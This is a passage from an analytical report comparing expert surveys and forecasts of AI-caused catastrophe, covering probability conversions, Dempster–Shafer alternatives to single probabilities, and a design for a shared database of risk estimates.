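Harms other than deaths and money probably explain less of the difference. MIT's examples of civilisation-scale intangible harm include the collapse of democratic norms or privacy, and such harms could account for much of the 18% for power centralisation. But if they dominated the whole study, false information should have ranked near the top for catastrophe, and its estimate was only 12.8%. The monthly panel's experts didn't expect a sudden collapse of democracy either. Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected about as many authoritarian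 states among the ten largest economies in 2040 as now. The experts had to assume rapid AI progress before they saw a substantial chance, about 25%, that two of the eight democracies in that group would become authoritarian.

The effect of the choice of respondents is harder to test, because the two panels never answered the same question. The MIT specialists rated only the risks they knew about, but Saeri and colleagues also asked all 272 of them to name their three greatest concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27%, and 22% chose dangerous capabilities. Concern about these risks therefore extended beyond the people who rated them, but this doesn't show whether the whole panel was more worried than other experts.

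These explanations can easily account for a gap between 16% and 21.5%, but only if many of the MIT raters were thinking about money. If they all meant a million deaths, the comparable figure from the monthly panel would be about 1.5%. The panel never estimated that chance directly. The figure comes from a straight line between its 16% for 50 deaths and its 0.3% for losing a tenth of humanity by 2030, on a chart where both scales go up in powers of ten. Even a median of 9% from the MIT specialists would then be six times as high as the monthly panel's figure.

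Drawing such a line assumes that rare disasters follow the same pattern as smaller ones. The Federation of American Scientists reports that JASON, a group of scientists that advises the Pentagon, used this assumption to estimate a 7% chance of another attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 within ten years. It's a strong assumption for AI, where the largest disasters might have quite different causes from the smaller ones. The 1.5% is also probably too high, because the 16% includes events that cost $100 billion and kill nobody.

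A third set of forecasts is harder to explain. To check their estimates, Saeri and colleagues cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether, before 2032, an AI malfunction will cause an event with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. One undated copy of the question, Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, gives a 68% chance based on 55 forecasters. Another Metaculus page, *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), lists the same question at 40%.

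Both figures are well above the monthly panel's 16%, even though the Metaculus thresholds are higher for both deaths and money. The Metaculus question covers a single event, so adding up losses across events can't explain the gap. The forecasters may have read "malfunction" broadly, or they may really disagree with the panel. The Metaculus figures are at least in the expected order relative to each other, since a version of the question with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion stood at 80%.

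### Which differences can be converted

Arithmetic can remove some of these differences. Time spans are the easiest to convert. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts' medians for a human-caused epidemic, 0.3% or 1.5% with more capable AI, cover a single year, 2028. To compare them with a five-year estimate, an analyst can calculate the chance of at least one such epidemic in five years:

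Five-year risk = 1 − (1 − annual risk)⁵

The results are an annual risk of 1.5% and a five-year risk of 7.3%. The formula assumes that the annual risk stays the same and that the experts know what it is. If the 1.5% instead reflects a 10% chance that the annual risk is 15% and a 90% chance that it is zero, the five-year risk is 0.1 × (1 − 0.85⁵), or 5.6%. Uncertainty about the annual risk therefore makes the five-year risk lower than the formula gives.

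Conditional estimates can be converted into overall ones when someone has also estimated how likely each condition is. The monthly panel allows a check, because its experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe both overall and under specific scenarios. For 2030, they gave 0.08% with slow progress, 1% with rapid progress and 0.3% overall. If those were the only two scenarios, these figures would imply a 24% chance of rapid progress. The figures for 2050 (1%, 5% and 2%) would imply 25%. The two results agree well, although the panel also had a moderate scenario and medians don't necessarily combine this way.

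Analysts can also convert a mean into a median, or the reverse, if the organisers publish each person's answers.

Other differences can only be resolved by asking a new question. No formula can convert a dollar threshold into a number of deaths, or separate the risk of a single disaster from that of losses accumulated over five years, because the original respondents didn't say which they meant. An organiser could mostly settle how the monthly panel and the MIT study compare by asking both groups for the chance that AI will cause a single event with at least a million deaths before 2031.

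Questions about many thresholds soon exhaust human panellists, which is one reason the Forecasting Research Institute built *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard of weekly forecasts by several AI models for many levels of harm and many dates. The forecasts could show how quickly the models' probabilities fall as the threshold rises, which would be better than assuming a straight line between two points, but they wouldn't show how quickly a human panel's probabilities would fall.

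A new question can also reduce three faults that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists for expert surveys: framing effects, selection bias and anchoring. Organisers can randomise its wording and examples, and put it to groups of people recruited in different ways.

Some disagreement remains even when everyone answers the same question, and no conversion between estimates can remove it. The clearest case is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, where the concerned participants gave 20% and the sceptics 0.12% after eight weeks of discussing one definition and one deadline.

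*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used conditional questions to separate economists' disagreement about how fast AI will improve from their disagreement about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Beliefs about the effects accounted for most of the disagreement. The survey that followed the 2022 tournament suggested that this was also true of disagreement about extinction risk.

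### What one probability hides

Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (May 2026) offers another explanation for such gaps. Two people may agree about the evidence for a catastrophe and differ only in how much they think is unknown. A single probability can't show this difference, so Lohn proposes two further measures from Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics.

Belief, in this technical sense, is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. In Lohn's example, a player has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because one side certainly has a star, and the Plausibility is 4/6, because two sides certainly don't. The gap of 3/6 represents ignorance about the three unseen sides. The probability of 1/3 is based only on the visible sides.

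Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one:

[C, N, I] = [certainty for, certainty against, ignorance]

Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The formula for probability leaves ignorance out, so very different triplets can give the same answer. A 25% chance of catastrophe could stand for either of these:

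| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

An expert who gives the upper triplet claims to know everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe fairly unlikely, while one who gives the lower triplet has almost no evidence either way and can't rule a catastrophe out. A policymaker might fund research in response to the lower triplet, but research wouldn't help if the upper one were right.

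Lohn applies this to the concerned participants' original 25% and the sceptics' 0.1%. Both groups could have a Belief of 0.0005, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the concerned group and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics. They would then agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it. This is only a mathematical possibility, and Lohn thinks the groups' actual reasons point to different Beliefs, with the concerned group more certain of the case for catastrophe and the sceptics more certain of the case against it.

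The recommendation is modest. Policymakers should go on asking for probabilities but add two questions, one about the evidence on each side.

The method can give very different results when an analyst combines experts' estimates. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and their evidence is independent. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.32, and the Plausibility is 1. If they represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the result depends on how the analyst handles the conflict between the experts. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales what is left, which gives a Belief of 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. The same two estimates can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32. Lohn acknowledges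 that the range of techniques, and the strange results some of them give, is an important shortcoming.

The conversion to a probability is questionable too. In the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the 25% is calculated from only 0.004 of the total, and the rest is ignorance. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would give about 50%, while dividing it according to a 1% base rate for such catastrophes would give 1.1%. The answer depends almost entirely on what is assumed where there is no evidence, which is also what the sceptics and the concerned participants disagree about.

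### The case for probabilities

In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) mocks the figure as a number people make up to avoid thinking about a complicated question. Replacing it with Belief and Plausibility wouldn't answer that complaint, because experts would have to make up two numbers instead of one. Lohn concedes that both approaches are attempts "to quantify the unknowable", but argues that the purpose is to describe and communicate risk better, and that accuracy is secondary.

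One advantage of probabilities is that anyone can score them. The Brier and log scores need one probability for each event, so an analyst would first have to convert each triplet to a single probability, which discards the ignorance the expert recorded. The two experts who both mean 25% would then get the same score whatever happened. The advantage is smaller for catastrophes because of the rare-event problem, and JASON likewise concluded that nobody can validate a model of rare events that have never occurred. Scoring is still useful for short-run questions and the individual steps in a risk model.

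The stronger argument comes from decisions. Suppose a $10 billion safeguard would prevent a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion. An expert with the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] gives three possible answers.

| Number used | Value | Expected loss avoided | Worth $10 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.001 | $0.1 billion | No |
| Probability | 0.25 | $25 billion | Yes |
| Plausibility | 0.997 | $99.7 billion | Yes |

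A government still has to choose one of these numbers or a rule for weighing them. Its choice implies a view about how likely the catastrophe must be to justify the cost, and it's better to state that view openly. Using Plausibility alone would justify almost any expense against almost any danger that nobody has studied.

Probabilities can also express doubt if an expert gives a range or says how far new evidence might move the estimate. One expert at 25% might expect to be between 24% and 26% a year from now. Another might see a 60% chance of dropping to 2% and a 40% chance of rising to about 60%, which also averages about 25%. The second expert's answer suggests to a policymaker that the next year's evidence is worth waiting for or paying for. Lohn objects that distributions impose a structure, such as a bell curve, that the evidence rarely justifies. That's fair, but a triplet also imposes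 a structure, and the rules for combining triplets impose more.

Risk models can include ignorance in a similar way. Jackson, Lohn and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each factor's probability depends on the factors that influence it. An analyst can mark a factor as very uncertain, see how much that affects the final estimate, and update it when a test or an incident provides evidence. Experts still have to supply many of the probabilities, which they find difficult.

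Numbers also make disagreement easier to discuss. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger points out that people in policy debates often assume a risk is large enough to matter without saying how large they think it is. With published probabilities, someone can say they are much more or less worried than the panel and explain what they think the panel missed.

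Lohn's two questions would take a panel a few minutes to answer, and the answers would be useful even without combining them by Dempster's or Yager's rule. The monthly panel could also test whether the answers measure anything. If "ignorance" means what Lohn says it does, the experts who report the most of it should change their estimates more than their colleagues when new evidence arrives.

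## How a shared database of estimates could work

The monthly panel and the MIT study were hard to compare largely because information was missing, such as whether a specialist who answered 20% was thinking of a million deaths or $100 billion in fraud. A shared database could collect that information and store it with each estimate. It would also have to let users combine the answers as they choose, mark estimates that events have made out of date, and prompt someone to ask the experts again.

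Nobody seems to have built such a database for AI risk. Some parts are already routine in banking, aviation and insurance. Jackson and colleagues proposed others in September 2026, in the published conclusions of a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Nobody has specified the rest, including what a single record should hold, so a designer has to infer it from what went wrong in earlier studies.

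### Laws that require estimates without fixing a method

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may comply by following the Code or show compliance by other means, and the European Commission was due to start enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026. Companies that sign the Code commit to writing, applying and updating a safety framework. They must also trace how a harm could come about (risk modelling) and judge how likely and how severe it would be (risk estimation).

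Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories accept that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code never defines the state of the art for risk modelling, and that specialists don't agree on it. One company could therefore ask its staff to estimate the chance of a million deaths while another calculated expected losses in dollars, and a regulator couldn't compare the two. A shared database could give both companies the same questions, though it couldn't make their estimates right.

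Thresholds in law also differ from those in surveys. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers to assess catastrophic risks, which Jackson and colleagues summarise as risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The monthly panel's 62% estimate was for at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The two thresholds nearly match on deaths but differ a hundredfold on money, so a company couldn't use the panel's figure to meet the California requirement without asking the question again with the law's thresholds.

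Regulators in other fields disagree about how far to rely on estimates as evidence of safety. US aviation rules require any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, as Murray and colleagues note. By contrast, Touzet and colleagues explain that the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies submarines, accepts only evidence verifiable by observation, measurement or testing, which rules out probabilistic risk assessments.

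Experts' estimates of AI catastrophe are much closer to what the submarine programme rejects. They are better suited to deciding what to test or guard against first than to certifying that a system is safe. Jackson and colleagues draw a related distinction between enforcing a risk limit, which may need a cautious upper bound, and choosing between safeguards, for which a lower bound can be enough. A record should therefore show which kind of estimate it holds.

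### Pooled losses and published risks

Banks estimate future losses from fraud and internal failures by modelling how often such losses occur and how large they are, but a single bank sees few of the very large ones. In 2002 a group of banks therefore founded ORX, an association whose members submit records of their own losses and receive the combined, anonymised data. Each member receives far more data than it submits, which gives it a good reason to keep contributing. An expert who contributes an opinion about AI gets much less in return, so a database of estimates would probably have to pay contributors.

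ORX collects records of past events, and an AI database would need those too, for scoring and for seed questions. Cyber insurance shows how such records can be used alongside expert opinion. Touzet and colleagues report that insurers are pressing for estimates of cyber risk in money, although many organisations keep their breaches private. One leading method, Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), splits the risk into factors and simulates the losses, often using ranges that experts give for each factor. Its users also tend to assume that the factors are independent and that extreme values are rare, which can understate the worst losses. Insurers would need these assumptions less if the database held each expert's answers for all the factors, because those answers would show which experts give high estimates for every factor.

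The UK government's National Risk Register is a precedent for publishing risk estimates. It plots risks such as pandemics and cyber attacks on one grid, by category of likelihood and impact. The grid is easy to read, but two risks in the same box may differ severalfold in likelihood or impact. An AI database could use a similar chart as its front page, with links to the full records.

### One record, field by field

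The MIT study's 21.5% figure for dangerous capabilities shows how much information a record has to hold. The entries below come from Saeri and colleagues, but the choice of fields is inferred from problems in comparing studies.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Divide 100 points among five levels of harm from "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" (full definition attached) |
| Threshold | Top level: over 1 million deaths, $100 billion or more in losses, or the top level of any other kind of harm on the scale |
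| Dates | Asked September to November 2025, for the five years to September 2030 (elsewhere "late 2030") |
| Scenario | Business as usual: no additional safeguards specific to AI |
| Respondents | 120 panel members who said they knew the subject |
| Individual answers | Link to the study's public data |
| Pooling rule | Mean, with equal weights |
| Pooled estimate | 21.5% |
| Interval | 16.9% to 26.4%, for the mean only |
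| Reasons | Selected anonymous comments, not linked to numbers |
| Related estimates | 12% with pragmatic mitigations |
| How to settle it | No agreed rule |
| Funding | Commonwealth Bank of Australia |
| Version | Final answers after three rounds, published June 2026 |

Filling in the form exposes small inconsistencies that are easy to miss in a long paper. The period ends in September 2030 in one passage and in late 2030 in another, so it's unclear whether a disaster that November would count. The interval is a "confidence" interval in the main text and a "credible" interval in the supplement. A 95% credible interval usually means a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true value, so a reader could easily conclude that there is a 95% chance the risk lies between 16.9% and 26.4%, which bootstrapping the panel's answers can't show. The record should therefore explain in a sentence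 what the interval measures.

The panellists' reasons are less useful because Saeri and colleagues published them without the panellists' estimates. One panellist expected pragmatic mitigations to include limits on computing power and compulsory testing before release, which are demanding measures. A government would learn much more from that comment if it also knew whether the person's estimate fell by two points or by 20.

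### Keeping the answers and the wording

Saeri and colleagues reported a mean, but a reader may prefer the median, or may want to leave out people who work for AI companies. Anyone with the individual answers can make these changes in a few minutes. For dangerous capabilities, the public data could replace a rough guess of about 9% with the actual median.

Individual answers also preserve how each person's estimates fit together. Touzet and colleagues reproduce a scale by Paté-Cornell that ranks risk analyses by how fully they describe uncertainty. Level 3 is a single best estimate, such as the headline figure of 21.5%. Level 4 is one curve showing the chance of each size of loss, and level 5 is a family of such curves, whose spread shows how much the sources disagree. Each MIT rater divided 100 points among five levels of harm, which is enough to draw a rough curve for that rater, so the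 individual answers would support a level 5 analysis without another survey.

The original wording needs the same protection, because even careful summaries change it. MIT's web page introduces the study's results with the phrase "under current trajectories", which a reader could reasonably take to include safeguards that governments are already planning. The panellists had to leave those out. The page also gives the period as "the next five years", which will mislead anyone who reads it in 2028. The monthly panel's mistake of treating a forecast share of votes as a probability came to light only because outsiders could read the question.

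A database could still show short summaries and let users search by standard categories, as long as the full question was one click away and no editor could overwrite it.

### From first question to score

Suppose a bank regulator wants to know how likely AI-assisted fraud is to cost the country's banks at least $1 billion in a single year before 2031. An editor would first search the database for the same question. If it was new, the editor would write down the threshold, the deadline and the source to be used to settle the answer, and perhaps ask a panel of language models to check the draft for ambiguities. The steps that follow all come from existing studies, but nobody has yet combined them in one system.

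Respondents need to be chosen more carefully than they are in most surveys. The 272 members of the MIT panel judged their own expertise, and on average each claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 risks. Few people can be specialists in eight subjects, although some do work across many. For the fraud question, an editor could ask for evidence of relevant work, such as a job in fraud prevention, and record it so that users can see whether a stricter definition of "expert" changes the result.

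The experts would then take a short training in probability and answer seed questions, such as ones about fraud losses that the banks have not yet published. An analyst can still use these answers to weight the experts years later.

Each expert would estimate in private, discuss their reasons with the others, and estimate again. The database should keep both estimates, since only the first is free of the other experts' influence.

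The editor should choose the pooling rule before seeing any answers, because the choice alone can move a result from 13.2% to 0.7%. Publishing the mean and the median together would make it harder to pick the more dramatic one afterwards.

The fraud estimate would get a score by 2031, but most estimates of catastrophe never will. Jackson and colleagues point out that a risk model is meant to prevent the outcomes that could validate it. The workshop did not solve this problem, but it produced two partial substitutes for scoring.

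One way to test a model is to check how it behaves. In a sensitivity analysis, an analyst changes each input and sees how much the result changes. If doubling the assumed number of attackers barely changes the estimate, an error in that number matters little. Analysts can also use Shapley values, which divide a result among its inputs, to see whether the same factors matter most when different experts supply the numbers. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass both checks and still be wrong.

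The other substitute is to test one part of the model by experiment. For example, if experts estimate that AI doubles a beginner's chance of completing one step of an attack, researchers can check that figure with a controlled trial. This is stronger evidence because the trial could show that the experts were wrong. The database could mark which parts of each model have passed such a trial.

### When an estimate expires

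Even if nothing happens, an estimate with a fixed deadline goes out of date. If the MIT panel's 21.5% was right in September 2025, the risk was spread evenly over the five years, and no such catastrophe had occurred by December 2026, then 45 of the 60 months remained:

Remaining risk = 1 − (1 − 0.215)^(45/60) ≈ 16.6%

A database could show both numbers, with a note that the second is a calculation and not a new opinion. The calculated number would be too low for panellists who expected most of the danger near 2030.

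Conditional estimates can go out of date faster. California enacted its law on 29 September 2025, the same month as the first round of the MIT study. If the law counts as an additional safeguard specific to AI, the study's business-as-usual scenario was out of date before the panel had finished answering.

Participants in the workshop did not agree on how often to update a risk model. They generally agreed that a fixed schedule isn't enough, because it is too slow when AI is changing fast and wastes money when it isn't. Jackson and colleagues suggest four events that could prompt an update: the release of a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack, a new test result, and evidence against one of the model's main assumptions.

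Maintainers can notice the last of these only if somebody has written the assumptions down. Jackson and colleagues propose listing them for each number in a model, with the evidence and the degree of confidence behind each one. Maintainers would then watch incident databases, reports on criminals' methods, and logs of how people use AI systems. One MIT panellist's comment on AI that pursues its own goals contains an assumption that could be listed this way. The panellist expected that by 2030 AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours. Evaluators measure this regularly, and AI may well pass that mark years early. If it does, the database should flag every estimate that relied on the 2030 date.

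The absence of an expected change should also start a review. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage when the yearly figures show no effect.

Repeating a full panel after every new AI system would be expensive and would exhaust the experts. It would be cheaper to rerun the questions on language models, see which estimates change most, and ask the experts about only those. The models' answers would only determine which questions to ask again and would not replace the old estimates. The database should keep old versions visible, with the reason for each change. An outline of a safety framework that METR (2025) matched to the EU Code already has sections for record keeping, reassessment triggers and a changelog, so companies that follow it will keep similar histories.

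### Worried volunteers, copied numbers and strategic answers

A database can't correct for unusually worried volunteers unless it records how each person joined. Suppose 40% of the raters on dangerous capabilities had nominated themselves and gave estimates averaging 30%, while the rest were invited and gave estimates averaging 16%. The overall mean would be 21.6%, almost exactly the published figure, and would hide the difference between the two groups. Recording how each rater joined would take one extra column. A random sample from a defined group, such as authors at certain conferences, would be better still, provided the database also reported how many people declined.

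The database should be equally open about financial interests. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the MIT study and reviewed its design, and two of the expert co-authors list the bank as their affiliation. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data, and nothing suggests otherwise. Two people could hardly change the results of so large a panel, but they could change those of a small one, so each record should let users recalculate the estimate without anyone who has a stake in it.

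The more widely the database was used, the more its numbers would influence later estimates. Experts could give their estimates before seeing any earlier ones, but what they had read elsewhere could still influence them. Asking which published estimates they remember would help an analyst judge how independent their answers are. The same people also appear in several studies. Four of the workshop paper's 11 authors also co-wrote the MIT study, and many of that study's co-authors served on its panel. A permanent code for each expert would keep users from counting one person's opinion more than once.

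Some experts may deliberately give estimates that are too high or too low, to bring about regulation or prevent it. If five of 120 raters answered 100% instead of an honest 20%, the mean would rise by 3.3 percentage points, while the median would hardly move. Publishing both would limit the damage. Scoring the same people on short-run questions would expose those who habitually exaggerate, but not those who lie only on the politically important question. Experts would be more tempted to lie if regulators tied a legal limit to the combined estimate, which is another reason not to use the estimates in pass-or-fail decisions.

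### Anonymity and dangerous detail

Experts may speak more freely if nobody can trace an answer to them, but readers want to know whom they are trusting. The MIT study handles this fairly well by naming most of its panel, as co-authors or in the acknowledgements, without linking any name to an answer. A database could add the permanent codes, with an independent keeper holding the list that connects them to names. Those running it would still have to be careful with small groups. Only two of the MIT panellists gave Africa as their region, so publishing each person's region next to their answers could identify those two.

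Employees of AI companies face a further risk because if one of them records a 30% chance of disaster, a lawyer could later use the estimate as evidence that the company knew of the danger. Workshop participants raised a similar worry about anyone who discloses a risk before a remedy exists, and suggested safe-harbour rules to protect people who report in good faith. They also pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines were reluctant to give safety information directly to their regulator.

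A detailed risk model can help attackers as well as defenders, because it shows which step of an attack is hardest and how much AI helps with it. Participants favoured tiered disclosure, with general findings open to everyone and detailed scenarios and numbers shared only with trusted technical bodies. They thought a model's structure is often more useful to others than its raw numbers, which can be more sensitive and apply less well elsewhere.

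Tiers conflict with the principle of letting everyone pool the answers again. As a compromise, the keeper could run calculations on request. A researcher could get the median excluding industry employees' answers, for example, without seeing the restricted answers or reasons. Most questions, such as those about fraud or unemployment, involve little that needs hiding, so the public tier could hold everything.

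### Overlapping categories and false precision

Saeri and colleagues chose the 24 risk categories partly because the designers meant them to be mutually exclusive, but the categories overlap in practice. A database can handle this overlap by filing each estimate under an event and attaching every category label that applies.

Individual answers can narrow the uncertainty for existing estimates. For example, two hypothetical raters might estimate the chance of a catastrophe in two categories.

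| | Dangerous capabilities | Weapons and cyberattacks | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 40% | 2% | 40% to 42% |
| Rater B | 3% | 40% | 40% to 43% |
| Mean | 21.5% | 21% | |

For each rater, the chance of at least one catastrophe must lie between the larger of the rater's two answers and their sum, so both raters believe it is at least 40%. From the means alone, which are the same as in the MIT study, it could be anywhere from 21.5% to 42.5%. An analyst could calculate these bounds for each MIT panellist who rated both categories.

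The decimal in 21.5% means little when the interval is almost ten points wide. The database should store each answer exactly as the expert gave it, since rounding made superforecasters' estimates less accurate, but its charts could show "about 20%". For very small probabilities, a scale in powers of ten would show the difference between 0.1% and 1% without suggesting that anyone knows the second digit.

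### Who would maintain it

Jackson and colleagues report that some participants wanted AI companies to produce the basic risk models for their own systems, and outside evaluators to check, challenge or extend them. No organisation should both advise a company and audit it. The paper also lists random assignment of evaluators as a subject for research, since a company that can't choose its auditor has less influence over the result.

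Participants liked the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which brings together many independent models of the climate, but also saw its faults. It works by consensus, so governments can press for milder conclusions, and Jackson and colleagues write that its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change. AI companies and rival states would have similar reasons to press for milder conclusions. Wide participation would make a body more legitimate but slower and easier to pressure, while a small expert body might struggle to win trust or get information.

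A database could avoid part of this problem by never issuing an official estimate of its own. Independent panels would supply the estimates, and users would choose how to combine them. The staff would check that records are complete, protect restricted material and flag expired estimates. Governments would have less to gain from pressuring the staff, although they could still influence which questions get funding.

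Funding is likely to be the hardest part. Workshop participants thought risk modelling was already short of resources and doubted that it could keep up with new risks. At the monthly panel's rate of $2,000 per expert per year, a panel of 339 costs $678,000 a year in fees, not counting the work of writing questions and checking answers. Storing records is much cheaper, but Aird's spreadsheet shows the risk of relying on one person's spare time for upkeep. A levy on AI companies could cover these costs, if the companies had no say in the questions or the choice of experts. Insurers and banks might also contribute, because they need estimates of AI-related losses.

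A sensible first version would cover one field, probably cybercrime, which has records of losses, measurable steps that can be used for seed questions, and insurers who want the results. Within a year or two, it would be clear whether anyone keeps the entries up to date.
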